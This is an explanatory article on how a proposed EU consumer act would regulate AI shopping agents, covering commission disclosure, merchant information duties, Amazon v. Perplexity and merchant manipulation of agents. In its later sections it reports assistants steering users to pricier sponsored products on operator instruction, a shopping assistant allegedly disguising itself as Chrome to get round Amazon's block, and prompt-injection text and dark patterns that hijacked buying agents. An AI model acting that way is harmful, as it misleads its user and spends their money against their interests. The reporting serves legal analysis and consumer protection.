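Article 26(4)(b) would sometimes require Marta's agent to ask before it buys, even if she has told it never to ask. According to Legal 500, the clause would apply if Fetchwell were paid for proposing the contract or if there were "any conflict of interest" between Fetchwell and the merchant. The agent would then have to tell Marta about the payment or conflict and get her approval for that purchase. The recitals give sponsored suggestions and a preference for a merchant's products as examples.

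Unlike a sponsored suggestion, a preference need not involve money. Fetchwell might favour Ohrwerk because it owns shares in the shop, or because Ohrwerk supplies it with valuable customer data. The words "any conflict of interest" seem broad enough to cover both, so the clause would probably still apply if Fetchwell replaced a commission with some other favour.

A good purchase would not help Fetchwell either. A breach of the agent rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority could act over a missing notice even if Marta got the best headphones on the market.

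### The same headphones at two prices

Suppose Ohrwerk now charges €140 for the headphones and pays Fetchwell a 5% commission, or €7. Another shop, Klangbude, sells the same model for €125 and pays Fetchwell nothing. Marta has turned off confirmation.

The agent can order from Klangbude while she sleeps, but before ordering from Ohrwerk it has to tell her about the commission and wait for her answer. This would be true even if Klangbude had sold out and Ohrwerk had the best remaining offer, because the commission triggers the clause regardless of how good the choice is.

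Buying from Ohrwerk costs Marta €15 more than buying from Klangbude. Fetchwell gets €7 of that, and Ohrwerk keeps €133, which is still €8 more than Klangbude charges. A shop with high prices can pay more for recommendations than a cheaper competitor can afford, and its customers cover the cost.

As Legal 500 describes it, the clause would not ban this commission, limit its size or oblige the agent to choose the cheaper shop. It also does not appear to require the agent to mention Klangbude. The agent could send Marta a message such as "Ohrwerk, €140. We earn a commission on this purchase", and she could approve the purchase without learning that the same headphones cost €125 elsewhere.

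*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes nearly the same situation and calls it the "agentic loyalty problem". A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but chooses the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. According to the paper, the problem is that the user may not know about the lower offer. A notice about the deal gives the user a reason to be suspicious, but the user would still have to search for the $425 offer.

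Other rules close part of this gap. If Fetchwell advertised that its agent always finds the lowest price, the general ban on misleading consumers would apply. If Marta had asked for the cheapest offer, the agent would have ignored her instructions, and she might have a claim for the price difference. But she set only a limit of €150, and both offers are below it.

The clause also leaves some doubt about what the notice must contain. A sentence in Fetchwell's terms of service saying that it "may earn commissions from some merchants" would hardly be enough, since the duty concerns a particular contract. However, Legal 500 does not mention a duty to state the amount. Marta might treat a payment of €7 very differently from one of 10 cents, but without a figure she couldn't tell which it was.

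### How agents earn money

A provider can charge its users, charge merchants, sell advertising or sell its own goods through the agent. Many providers combine these. Charging users is the simplest option under Article 26(4)(b), but consumers would then have to pay for something they may be used to getting free.

ChatGPT is an example of the second. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside the chatbot in September 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each completed sale and charged users nothing. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout feature that earned OpenAI the fee. A provider with the same arrangement could argue under Article 26 that merchants pay it to handle orders and not to propose them. The argument is weak if enabling the feature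 also improves a merchant's ranking, because the provider then has a financial reason to prefer some merchants to others.

Advertising can appear beside an assistant's answer or inside it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of tests of how people judge advertising in AI answers, cites OpenAI and Perplexity for the approach of leaving the answer unchanged and adding the advertisement separately. That works on a screen with room for both, but an agent that orders one pair of headphones overnight has no such screen. If the seller also buys advertising from the agent's provider, the provider has a reason to favour that seller. It is uncertain whether ordinary advertising revenue amounts to a conflict of interest, but a large advertising contract would be hard to dismiss as a possible conflict.

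Merchants may also pay someone other than the agent's provider. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver advertisements through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. If Fetchwell's agent used a product search tool that carried such advertisements, Ohrwerk might pay the tool's operator while Fetchwell received nothing. The clause, as Legal 500 summarises it, concerns payments to the agent's provider, so Marta's agent might act on a search result that Ohrwerk had paid for and buy without asking her. If the operator shared its income with Fetchwell, the clause would apply.

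### A duty of loyalty, or part of one

Scannell and Casey, writing for Legal 500, call Article 26(4)(b) a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". In law, a duty of loyalty obliges an agent to put the interests of the person it acts for first. They expect the clause to divide the market. An agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its instructions, while one funded by commissions, affiliate fees or sponsored placements would have to stop and ask each time it proposed a contract affected by that funding.

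The comparison fits one part of the duty well. A human agent who secretly takes a commission from the other side commonly breaches the duty, but may keep the money if the client knows about it and agrees. Fetchwell's software would likewise have to disclose the commission and get consent. But the traditional duty is wider: the client's agreement has to be properly informed, and the agent still has to serve the client. A human buyer who disclosed the €7 commission but not the €125 offer would probably breach that duty, while Fetchwell might not breach this clause by doing the same.

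American proposals state the wider duty openly. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a one-page summary of a draft AI AGENT Act that would give agents a duty of loyalty to their users and restrict how businesses make money from user data. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) argues in an issue brief that the law should treat the businesses behind agents as fiduciaries, who are legally required to act in someone else's best interests. The duty would cover both the company that trained the underlying model and the one that offers the agent to users. If Fetchwell rented its model from an AI laboratory, the laboratory would owe Marta loyalty too.

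Such an open duty would deal better with the silence about Klangbude. It would also be harder to enforce, since somebody would have to decide whether buying from Ohrwerk was in Marta's best interests. Ohrwerk might, for example, deliver two days sooner or handle returns without an argument. Under Article 26(4)(b), an authority would only need to check contracts and server logs to establish whether there was a payment or a tie, whether the agent disclosed it and whether Marta approved. But Fetchwell could meet every requirement and still serve her badly.

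Busch is more positive. Dolejš reports that Busch considers the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal and sees the duty to inform as a way to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents". *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law article, uses that phrase for personal AIs that claim to represent their user while covertly working for others. Article 26(4)(b) would address the secrecy, but Fetchwell could still take money from merchants while acting on Marta's instructions, provided that she knew and agreed each time.

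The privilege that Scannell and Casey describe would also cost money. Suppose a subscription costs €5 a month, or €60 a year. A 5% commission would bring in the same amount on €1,200 of purchases. The subscription would add 1.2% to the bill of someone who spends €5,000 a year through the agent, but 20% for someone who spends €300. People who buy little would therefore tend to use agents that merchants pay for, and those agents would keep interrupting them to ask for confirmation. They would at least have a chance to refuse a bad offer, unlike subscribers who had switched confirmation off.

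Charging the user for an agent does not remove its conflict of interest, either. If Fetchwell charged Marta €5 a month and still took Ohrwerk's €7 commission, the agent would still have to ask her. To sell an agent that can act without asking, Fetchwell would have to give up commissions on paying customers' orders or offer a separate version that never earns them.

### A retailer's own assistant

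Suppose Ohrwerk puts a buying assistant on its own website. No outside merchant pays Ohrwerk, but it profits from every sale. Busch warns that an agent run by a merchant may have an inherent incentive to steer consumers to the merchant's own products, and that consumers may not be able to see this. Because the recitals mention a preference for a merchant's products, the assistant would probably have to ask Marta before every purchase of Ohrwerk's goods.

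On that reading, Article 26 would require Ohrwerk to offer Marta a setting without confirmation, but Article 26(4)(b) would prevent the assistant from ever acting on it. Ohrwerk could argue that the clause must mean something narrower, since a conflict "with the merchant" implies two businesses. It could add that nobody expects a shop's own assistant to recommend a competitor.

Ohrwerk's argument is strongest for repeat orders. If Marta tells the assistant to send the same ear pads every six months, she has already chosen the product and the shop, so the assistant has little room to steer her. The argument is weaker if the assistant chooses among brands on which Ohrwerk earns different margins. It is weaker still on a marketplace that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders, where Marta might reasonably believe that the assistant compares them fairly. Busch similarly asks for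 rules that distinguish agents embedded in a marketplace from independent agents and from those built into an operating system. Legal 500's description of the clause includes no such distinction.

### Flat fees and universal commissions

Ohrwerk might instead pay Fetchwell €50,000 a year as a "partner", whatever the agent buys. Fetchwell could then say that it receives no payment for proposing any particular contract. But it would want Ohrwerk to renew, and Ohrwerk would look at how many orders the fee brought in. The second half of the clause, on conflicts of interest, seems intended to cover this arrangement. Fetchwell would have a much better case if every merchant paid the same rate for technical access and the fee had no effect on selection.

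If every merchant instead pays the same 5%, Fetchwell has less reason to prefer one shop to another. But it still earns more when Marta buys the more expensive headphones, €7 on the €140 pair compared with €6.25 on the €125 pair. It also earns nothing if she decides to keep her old headphones, and it has no reason to search shops that refuse to pay.

A fixed fee of €3 per order would remove the incentive to choose the higher price, but not the incentive to buy something. The literal wording would cover both arrangements, because "any payment for proposing a contract" includes a uniform one. Every order would then need Marta's approval and come with the same notice.

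The clause could defeat its own purpose if the notice appears too often. Marta can learn something about a purchase from a notice that appears on one in ten, but if it appears on all of them, she learns only how Fetchwell makes money and will soon stop reading it. The Commission could have kept the notices rare by limiting the clause to payments that differ between merchants. Authorities would then have had to work out how each payment affects an agent's choices, and providers would have had a strong incentive to present their fees as uniform. The broader rule is easier to apply, but agents that take commissions from every merchant would produce many requests that people approve without thinking.

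### Paid rankings in existing law

EU law lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Since May 2022, that list has included showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The European Commission says the proposed act would keep the list. If Fetchwell showed Marta ten pairs of headphones and Ohrwerk had paid to come first, Fetchwell would have to tell her so under current law.

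The ban targets payments for a better ranking. The recitals of the directive that introduced it count a higher commission as such a payment if it leads to a better ranking. They exclude general charges, such as listing fees and memberships, unless the aim is to improve a product's ranking. Article 26(4)(b) appears to cover more, as a comparison of four arrangements suggests. The entries in the comparison are inferences from the two rules.

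| Arrangement | Existing ban on undisclosed paid rankings | Article 26(4)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Ohrwerk pays extra to come first | Disclosure | Disclosure and approval |
| Every merchant pays the same 5% | Probably no duty | Disclosure and approval, read literally |
| Ohrwerk pays a yearly fee for general services | Probably no duty | Probably disclosure and approval |
| Ohrwerk's assistant prefers Ohrwerk's goods | No duty unless someone pays for position | Probably disclosure and approval |

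The existing ban is also designed for search results that can be labelled. An agent that compares offers internally and then places an order shows its user no list, so a merchant could pay for first place in a ranking that no consumer sees.

The approval requirement is more unusual. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that, under Article 11(1) of the proposed act, an influencer would have to mark each paid communication with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". A label is enough there because followers still decide whether to buy. If Marta has switched confirmation off, the agent makes that decision for her, and unless it pauses for her approval, she would see the label only after the order had gone out.

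EU law is stricter about investment advice. Advisers who tell clients that their advice is independent may not keep commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. A similar rule for shopping agents would let Fetchwell take Ohrwerk's money only if it stopped calling its agent independent. The Commission chose disclosure and approval instead, so the effect of its rule depends largely on whether people make good use of the information in the notice.

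### Do assistants steer people towards sponsors?

Many AI models will recommend a worse deal if the company running them asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, in which the operator's instructions gently nudged each model towards sponsored products. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* then tried to reproduce the result with ten open-source chat models and two from OpenAI, running each experiment 100 times per model and using another AI model to classify the answers. The central statistical estimate was 0.81, compared with 0.86 in the original study, so the finding seems to hold beyond one set of runs.

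However, these experiments tested chat assistants that recommended flights, not agents that spend money, and the assistants favoured sponsors because their instructions told them to. The experiments show that Fetchwell could make its agent favour Ohrwerk with a few sentences in its instructions, without retraining the model. They are not evidence that providers of shopping agents do this.

The same work tested prompts that users could add to counter this. The most effective one asks for a table and is about thirty tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Across the ten open-source models, it cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average, which would turn a rate of 80% into less than 2%. On the two OpenAI models, it cut the rate to zero. In Marta's case, a table would put €140 next to €125.

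This small request has a striking effect, but the user has to know there is something to guard against. The model must also have seen both offers. If Fetchwell removed Klangbude from the search results before they reached the model, no request from Marta could bring it back.

There is less evidence on whether disclosure helps. *LLMAdBench* notes that its effects have received comparatively little systematic evaluation. The paper compares different placements of an advertisement in an AI answer, each with and without the word "Sponsored" in front. It tests both partly because an advertisement inside the answer may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. If so, providers have a commercial reason to make the notice as faint as they can, and the ban on deceptive design would have to stop them. However, a preference for one layout over another is only weak evidence of whether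 a shopper would refuse a purchase.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses a design closer to that decision. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of all products as sponsored, so a person choosing without influence would pick a sponsored product about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored products moved up. Another used a chatbot that put them first but described them neutrally. A further group used a chatbot that was explicitly instructed to persuade people to choose them. The researchers then told participants about the sponsorship and let them choose again.

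The second choice resembles the confirmation that Article 26(4)(b) would require, since it comes after people learn who has been paying. The neutral and persuasive chatbots correspond to two ways Fetchwell could use the same notice. It could write "Ohrwerk pays us €7" above a plain description of the headphones, or above three warm paragraphs about their sound, written by a model with information about Marta's tastes. The clause would require the notice in both cases, but only the general rules on misleading and manipulative conduct would limit the persuasive text.

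Participants who changed their minds could pick another product, but Marta may see only one offer and have to either approve it or start again. The notice would give her an alternative if it also included the best offer from a merchant with no tie to Fetchwell: "Ohrwerk, €140, pays us €7. Klangbude, €125, pays us nothing." The clause, as Legal 500 describes it, would not require the notice to include the second offer, although Parliament and the Council could still add that requirement.

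## How merchants may present offers to agents

Ohrwerk has its own information duties under the Consumer Rights Directive, separate from what Fetchwell's agent must tell Marta. When an agent places the order, Marta may never see Ohrwerk's website, so she may miss the information on even a well-designed checkout page.

*Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, an analysis for British shops by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warns that giving the information to the agent is probably not enough, because UK law expects the consumer to have understood it at the point of purchase. The firm suggests that retailers could require agents to confirm that their users have understood the terms. If Ohrwerk did that, Marta would have to answer a question about every order, even after telling her agent never to ask. The EU directive is a little less strict, because Ohrwerk must give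 the information in clear and comprehensible language but doesn't have to prove that anyone read it.

### The order button

Article 8 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires a shop, directly before a consumer orders, to draw her attention clearly and prominently to the product's main features, the total price and, for a continuing contract, how long it lasts. The shop must also ensure that she explicitly acknowledges the duty to pay. If she orders by pressing a button, its label may contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear.

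The EU's Court of Justice reads this strictly. In a 2022 case, a hotel sued for cancellation charges after a guest did not turn up. The guest had booked through Booking.com by clicking a button marked "complete booking" in German. The court held that only the words on the button count, so a shop cannot rely on an explanation elsewhere on the page.

If a shop breaks the rule, the contract does not bind the consumer. For Ohrwerk that would be worse than an ordinary return, because Marta's right of withdrawal normally ends after 14 days, but the directive sets no such deadline for arguing that the order never bound her. A shop that had taken 1,000 agent orders at €139 each could have €139,000 of sales open to dispute.

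The risk depends on how the agent orders. An agent that operates a browser presses the same button as a human customer, and Ohrwerk can at least say that it labelled the button correctly. If the agent's software sends an order directly to Ohrwerk's computers, the labelling duty arguably does not apply, because it covers only ordering that involves "a button or a similar function". The duty to obtain an acknowledgement applies whatever the interface. Ohrwerk could add a field to the order record in which the agent confirms that payment is due. Busch raised the question of whether software can give that confirmation for its user under the existing directive.

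### How offers reach an agent

Many agents still read ordinary web pages. This needs no cooperation from the merchant, but checks designed for people can block the agent. Pinsent Masons mentions CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and 3D Secure, a step in which a bank may ask the cardholder to approve an online payment.

A merchant can also supply a product feed, a regularly updated list of its products with prices and stock levels. The French supermarket chain Carrefour connects its live catalogue to ChatGPT, where customers can find groceries, check availability and fill a basket. ChatGPT then passes the basket to Carrefour's website for payment and delivery. The customer completes the order on a page that Carrefour controls, which largely avoids the button problem but also means that an agent could not buy headphones for Marta while she is asleep.

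Checkout protocols let an agent complete a purchase. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, Marta's agent would send Ohrwerk the chosen product and her address. Ohrwerk's computers would reply with a total that includes tax and delivery, and the agent would accept it and send a payment token, a code that stands in for her card number. This exchange could include most of the facts that consumer law requires, but only as entries in a data record, where none of them would be "prominent."

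Other systems deal with permission to pay. According to the law firm Linklaters, Google's Agent Payments Protocol works with cards, bank transfers and some digital currencies, and uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to record what the user has authorised. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes, which include ways to verify an agent. A signed mandate could help Ohrwerk or Paylark show that Marta had allowed a purchase of up to €150, but it would not show that anyone had told her the headphones were orange.

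Offers to agents also have to be more exact than offers to people. Linklaters imagines one agent misreading a promotional message and triggering large orders by several others, all based on a discount that does not exist. A person who reads "up to 30% off" knows to check the item's price, but an agent may not, so a feed should give that price.

### What Article 27 would change

According to Legal 500, Article 27 would ease information duties where both sides of a transaction are automated. Its brief description doesn't specify which duties would no longer apply or what a merchant would have to do instead. The purpose of the existing duties gives some guidance on both.

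The condition is met when Marta's agent places an order with a system at Ohrwerk that accepts it without an employee. A furniture maker who answers each order personally would presumably keep all the ordinary duties. But nearly every web shop accepts orders automatically, so an agent using a browser on Ohrwerk's normal website might meet the condition too. Ohrwerk may not know that this visitor is software, and it would have to keep the full human checkout anyway, so the relief would help mainly where the two computers exchange data directly.

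Marta's side is arguably still automated if she approves each order in Fetchwell's app, since the definition of an automated system includes software under human oversight. Relief for Ohrwerk would do little harm in that case, because Article 26 would require the agent to show her the essential information before she approved.

If Marta has switched confirmation off, the two articles leave a larger gap. Fetchwell would have no duty to show her the information before the purchase, and Article 27 might relieve Ohrwerk of part of its own duty. She could then owe €139 before anyone had told her the price or the name of the shop. Whether that is acceptable depends on which duties Article 27 removes. Some exist only because a person is looking at a screen, while others provide facts that an agent or its user needs either way. The answers below are inferences from that difference.

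| Existing duty | Could it sensibly fall away? | What should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Show key facts prominently just before the order | Yes, a data record has no prominent place | The facts, in standard fields |
| Label the order button | Yes, where there is no button | An acknowledgement of the duty to pay |
| State the main features, total price and seller | Hardly, the agent needs them to compare offers | The whole duty |
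| Explain the right of withdrawal | Hardly, Marta needs it after delivery | An explanation that reaches her |
| Confirm the contract on a durable medium | Hardly, it may be the first thing she reads | An email or similar record |

The memorandum that accompanies the proposal supports a narrow reading. In it, the European Commission says it chose simplification measures that can reduce burdens "without loss of consumer protection". Exempting merchants from labelling a button that doesn't exist would meet that standard, but exempting them from stating the price would not.

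Existing law also has a model for getting the remaining information to Marta. When a medium has little space or time, such as a text message or a television advertisement, the Consumer Rights Directive lets the trader give the most important facts there and the rest in another suitable way. Ohrwerk could likewise put the price, the product and its own identity in the order record, with a link to a page where Marta can read the rest. The confirmation after the purchase would then repeat everything in a form she can keep.

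If a trader fails to inform the consumer about the right of withdrawal, current law extends the withdrawal period by up to 12 months. Suppose Ohrwerk explains the right only to Marta's agent, which never passes the explanation on. Marta would claim the longer period, and Ohrwerk would reply that Article 27 allowed it to deal with her agent. Parliament and the Council could prevent that argument by adding a sentence that says the explanation must reach the consumer personally.

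### The Consumer Rights Directive and COM(2026) 1110

Ohrwerk's information duties come from two laws. The directive on unfair practices requires certain facts in an "invitation to purchase", roughly an advertisement with a product and a price. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 7 of the proposed act would take over that duty and exempt traders who don't sell directly to consumers from giving a geographical address. The Consumer Rights Directive, which would remain in force, requires a longer list of pre-contractual information and an order button.

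Article 27 would help Ohrwerk much less if it eased only the duties in the act itself. The shop would still need an acknowledgement of the duty to pay, and without one it could still lose its claim to the price. An EU regulation can create exceptions to rules in a directive, but it should name those rules. Otherwise, a shop's right to payment would depend on how a court reads the phrase "information duties".

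The simplification proposal, COM(2026) 1110, would be the natural place to adapt the button rule because it amends the Consumer Rights Directive. The European Commission says the two proposals should be read together and describes the changes to the directive as "targeted" amendments that reduce administrative burdens for traders. That description could cover new wording for orders placed by software, but it doesn't show that the proposal includes any.

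Even if the two texts are consistent, they could take effect at different times. The act would apply directly, 12 months after it enters into force. The amendments to the directive would take effect only once member states write them into their own laws, and some are habitually late. Parliament and the Council could also change one text and not the other. For a while, Ohrwerk might be subject to an EU regulation written for orders without a button and a national law that still requires one.

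### Different prices for software

Suppose Ohrwerk charges people €139 for the headphones on its website but quotes agents €141 because their orders lead to more disputed payments. EU law contains no general duty to charge every customer the same price, so the shop could probably do this if it gave the agent €141 as the total price. It could also charge agents less, perhaps because it saves on advertising. An advertisement might still be misleading if it led people to believe that anyone could buy at €139, with or without an agent.

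Since 2018, EU rules on geo-blocking have generally prohibited shops from varying their prices because of a customer's nationality or place of residence. Ohrwerk could charge more to ship a parcel to Lisbon because of the distance, but it couldn't raise the price of the headphones because the agent's user is Portuguese. It also couldn't offer agents a withdrawal period of seven days, since consumers cannot waive the statutory 14 days.

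A price based on what the agent reveals about Marta is a harder case. If the agent opens with "headphones, at most €150", Ohrwerk's system could answer €149 instead of €139, so revealing her limit would cost her €10. The Consumer Rights Directive already requires online traders to disclose when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. It is unclear whether a price set from one stated limit counts. Even if it does, the disclosure would go to the agent, which might not treat it as a reason to look elsewhere. A well-designed agent would ask for the price first, without revealing her limit.

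The proposed act would add little here for most adults. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 13 would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out. A shop usually knows less about someone buying through an agent than about a logged-in customer, so an agent that protects its user's privacy could make this ban harder to enforce. Sibony and colleagues say they have yet to assess AI agents and personalised prices, and the two need to be assessed together.

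All of this concerns honest offers. Product descriptions written to deceive or hijack the software are a separate problem.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some merchants would rather not deal with other companies' agents at all. The best-known dispute concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon could ask the assistant to find and buy a product, and it would operate the website in her account.

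Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025. Bristows reports that Amazon argued Perplexity's Comet assistant breached Amazon's terms of use by finding items and making purchases for customers. Amazon also complained that the assistant presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had used a software update to get round a technical block. Perplexity replied that an assistant working for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer.

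The dispute over the injunction centred on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American statute from 1986 that prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Amazon had refused Perplexity permission to enter its systems, so the question was whether Perplexity was entering them or the customer was, using Perplexity's tool. The customer already had an account and permission to use it.

In March 2026 the trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, paused the order the same month, so Comet could keep working on Amazon.

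The appeals court vacated the injunction in the summer. According to Legal 500, it concluded "on the record before it" that, under the statute, the customer instructing Comet is the one who enters Amazon's systems. Perplexity could not have counted on that result, because in 2016 the same court had ruled against Power Ventures, which collected Facebook users' data with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop.

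The court ruled "on the record before it", so its decision may not extend to other agents. Comet works inside a browser on the customer's own device. A court might treat an agent differently if it runs on its provider's servers and logs in from there, because it looks more like a separate visitor. The ruling also left Amazon free to try to block Comet by technical means.

Amazon has commercial reasons to try. Comet competes with Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, which can also buy for customers. According to Pinsent Masons, Amazon has said that more than 300 million people have used Rufus and that it contributed to nearly $12 billion in annualised sales.

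### May a European shop turn agents away?

The American ruling would not bind a European court, which would apply different laws. The closest EU counterpart to the American statute is a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which requires member states to punish intentional access without right when the person gets past a security measure. An agent that defeats a technical block might meet that description, though one that merely ignores a sentence in Ohrwerk's terms would not. If there were a technical block, the court would also have to decide whose permission counts. Even if Fetchwell won, the ruling would establish only that its agent had committed no offence, and Ohrwerk would still have no duty to sell to it.

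European courts have ruled on a similar conflict over flights. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that collected flight data from Ryanair's site, compared prices and booked tickets for a commission, although Ryanair's terms prohibited automated extraction. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive did not prevent Ryanair from imposing such a restriction by contract if neither copyright nor the special database right protected its data. A year earlier, in another Ryanair case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had found that a travel portal did not compete unfairly by making bookings that broke the airline's terms, since it had not overcome a technical barrier. These cases suggest that a shop may restrict agents, and that a technical block gives it a stronger position than a contract clause alone.

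Merchants can have good reasons to refuse agents. Freshfields describes the risk of disputed contracts. Pinsent Masons says that large numbers of agents could overload a shop's computers or reserve scarce stock before human customers get to it, and that an agent might bypass an age check on alcohol. But the firm also warns that old clauses against "automated access" may prohibit agent purchases that the retailer would welcome.

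A merchant's total ban on AI shopping agents could be an unfair contract term. An article on the legal site Mondaq argues this under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, because consumers have a legitimate interest in using an online platform efficiently, which a blanket ban may restrict. The EU's directive on unfair terms uses a similar test of significant imbalance between the parties. The argument is fairly strong if a shop closes a customer's account and cancels her loyalty points because an agent once ordered ear pads for her. It is weaker if the shop simply declines the order, since businesses are normally free to choose their customers. Even if a court struck out the term, a CAPTCHA could still block agents.

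Competition law might help against the largest companies. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that Google could have abused a dominant position by refusing to make a charging app for electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. An agent provider could try a similar argument against a dominant marketplace, but the case would take years, and the argument wouldn't work against a shop of Ohrwerk's size.

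The proposed act does not appear to oblige merchants to accept agents, going by Legal 500's description of Articles 26 and 27, although the Commission's earlier review had suggested giving consumers a right to use one. *Digital Fairness in the EU*, a submission from the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, also asked for legislation that would let people use trusted applications to act on their behalf.

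The EU legislature can create such a right. Since 2018, EU law has required banks to let authorised payment and account services access a customer's account with her consent. Those services need a licence or registration, which gives the bank some assurance about who is requesting access. A bill in the US Senate, S. 5051, takes a similar approach to agents. Users could appoint an agent to deal with covered platforms on the same terms as themselves, including for purchases, while the agent's provider would have to register and certify that it meets its duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill does not settle when an agent's order legally binds its user.

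A right of access would also require agents to identify themselves, because a shop cannot grant access to software it mistakes for a person. Ohrwerk would then know when it could rely on Article 27 and which orders needed more evidence of consent. Without a right of access, however, identifying Marta's agent would make it easier for shops to block or overcharge it, so Fetchwell has a reason not to identify it. Many smaller shops would probably admit the agent even without such a right. Pinsent Masons warns that retailers whose products agents cannot find may miss a growing share of purchases, a risk that Amazon can bear far more easily than Ohrwerk.

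## When merchants manipulate agents

A merchant that wants more orders from shopping agents can cut its prices or try to influence how the agents choose. That influence can be ordinary marketing, such as a clearer product description, or it can be deception. The EU wrote its rules against deception with people in mind.

### What sways an agent's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how AI models choose products in a mock online shop. The models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to pick one of eight products laid out in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels so they could separate the effect of a label from the appeal of the product itself.

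The figures below are one set of results, from September 2025, converted into odds. A figure of 2 means the change doubles a product's odds of being picked over an otherwise equal one, and 0.5 means it halves them.

| Change to one product | Ordinary instructions | Told to ignore position and put price first |
|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Place in the top row | 1.9 | 0.8 |
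| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Notice that stock is low | 0.8 | No clear effect |
| Price 10% higher | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rating a tenth of a star higher | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The badge mattered most by far. On these figures, an agent choosing between the same headphones at €125 and €139 would pick the €139 pair about 45% of the time without the badge and 88% of the time with it. If the agent were instructed to put price first, those shares would be 33% and 40%. This stretches the results somewhat, since the models were choosing among eight different products, but it gives an idea of what a forged badge might be worth to Ohrwerk.

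Instructions helped, but an agent told to put price first gave much less weight to ratings as well as badges, so its user might save €14 and get worse headphones. Telling the agent only to ignore position reduced the top row's advantage from 1.9 to 1.5.

The "Sponsored" label made the agent less likely to choose a product. A merchant that discloses paid placement as required would therefore lose some agent orders to one that doesn't, which is a reason for authorities to check compliance.

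Merchants can also rewrite their product descriptions. When the researchers had an AI model do this for sellers, small changes aimed at the buying agent's preferences could raise a product's market share substantially. Such a description may be entirely true, much like the text shops have long tailored to search engines. If Ohrwerk used a true description of this kind, Marta would have no grounds for complaint under a ban on deception.

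Merchants cannot fully rely on these effects. In August 2025, placement in the top row multiplied a product's odds by 1.4, and a month later the same test gave 1.9. The most favorable column also varied by model, so no single position was best for all of them.

Microsoft researchers tested dishonest tactics in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with merchants' agents. Some merchants' agents invented credentials or popularity, or played on the fear of a bad choice. Others used the strongest tactic, sending text meant to take control of the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to merchants that used such text, and the two small models also fell for some of the other tactics. Customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying fast helped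 a merchant far more than offering a good product.

### Agents on deceptive websites

A website can also trick an agent through its layout. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) evaluated six browser agents with three underlying language models on test websites, including a shop, where the researchers could switch individual deceptive designs on and off. When a page contained one deceptive design, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

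The researchers measured separately how often the agents completed their tasks. An agent can complete its task and still be manipulated. Marta's agent could order the right headphones and leave in the basket a €12 carrying case that Ohrwerk had added. She would get what she asked for and might never look at the invoice.

*SusBench* (2025) tested agents on 55 real consumer websites. The researchers altered the pages to add nine types of deceptive design, wrote 313 tasks and compared five agents with 29 people. Most of the people did not notice the alterations. Both people and agents had trouble with preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information, but they resisted more obvious pressure fairly well.

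These results partly support Busch, who expects agents to be immune to "confirm shaming", where a site words the option to refuse so that choosing it feels embarrassing, and to cope better than people with nagging and countdown timers. Busch calls this benefit plausible but unproven. Agents don't get tired or embarrassed, but that doesn't help them much with pre-ticked boxes.

These tests used models released in 2025 or earlier. Today's agents run on considerably stronger models, but *DECEPTICON*, a December 2025 study with 700 web tasks, suggests that general capability doesn't by itself protect an agent from a misleading page. Deceptive designs succeeded against agents in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people, and larger models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. The success rates in the three studies are not comparable, because each team chose its own designs.

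Some methods have no human equivalent. Busch mentions picture edits that are invisible to people but change what an AI model recognises. Busch also mentions prompt injection, in which someone places commands in material an agent will read, and the agent mistakes them for its user's instructions. The agent could then make an unwanted purchase, transfer money or leak personal data.

### Article 10 and the ten blacklisted designs

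Article 10 is the proposed act's main rule on manipulative websites. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers".

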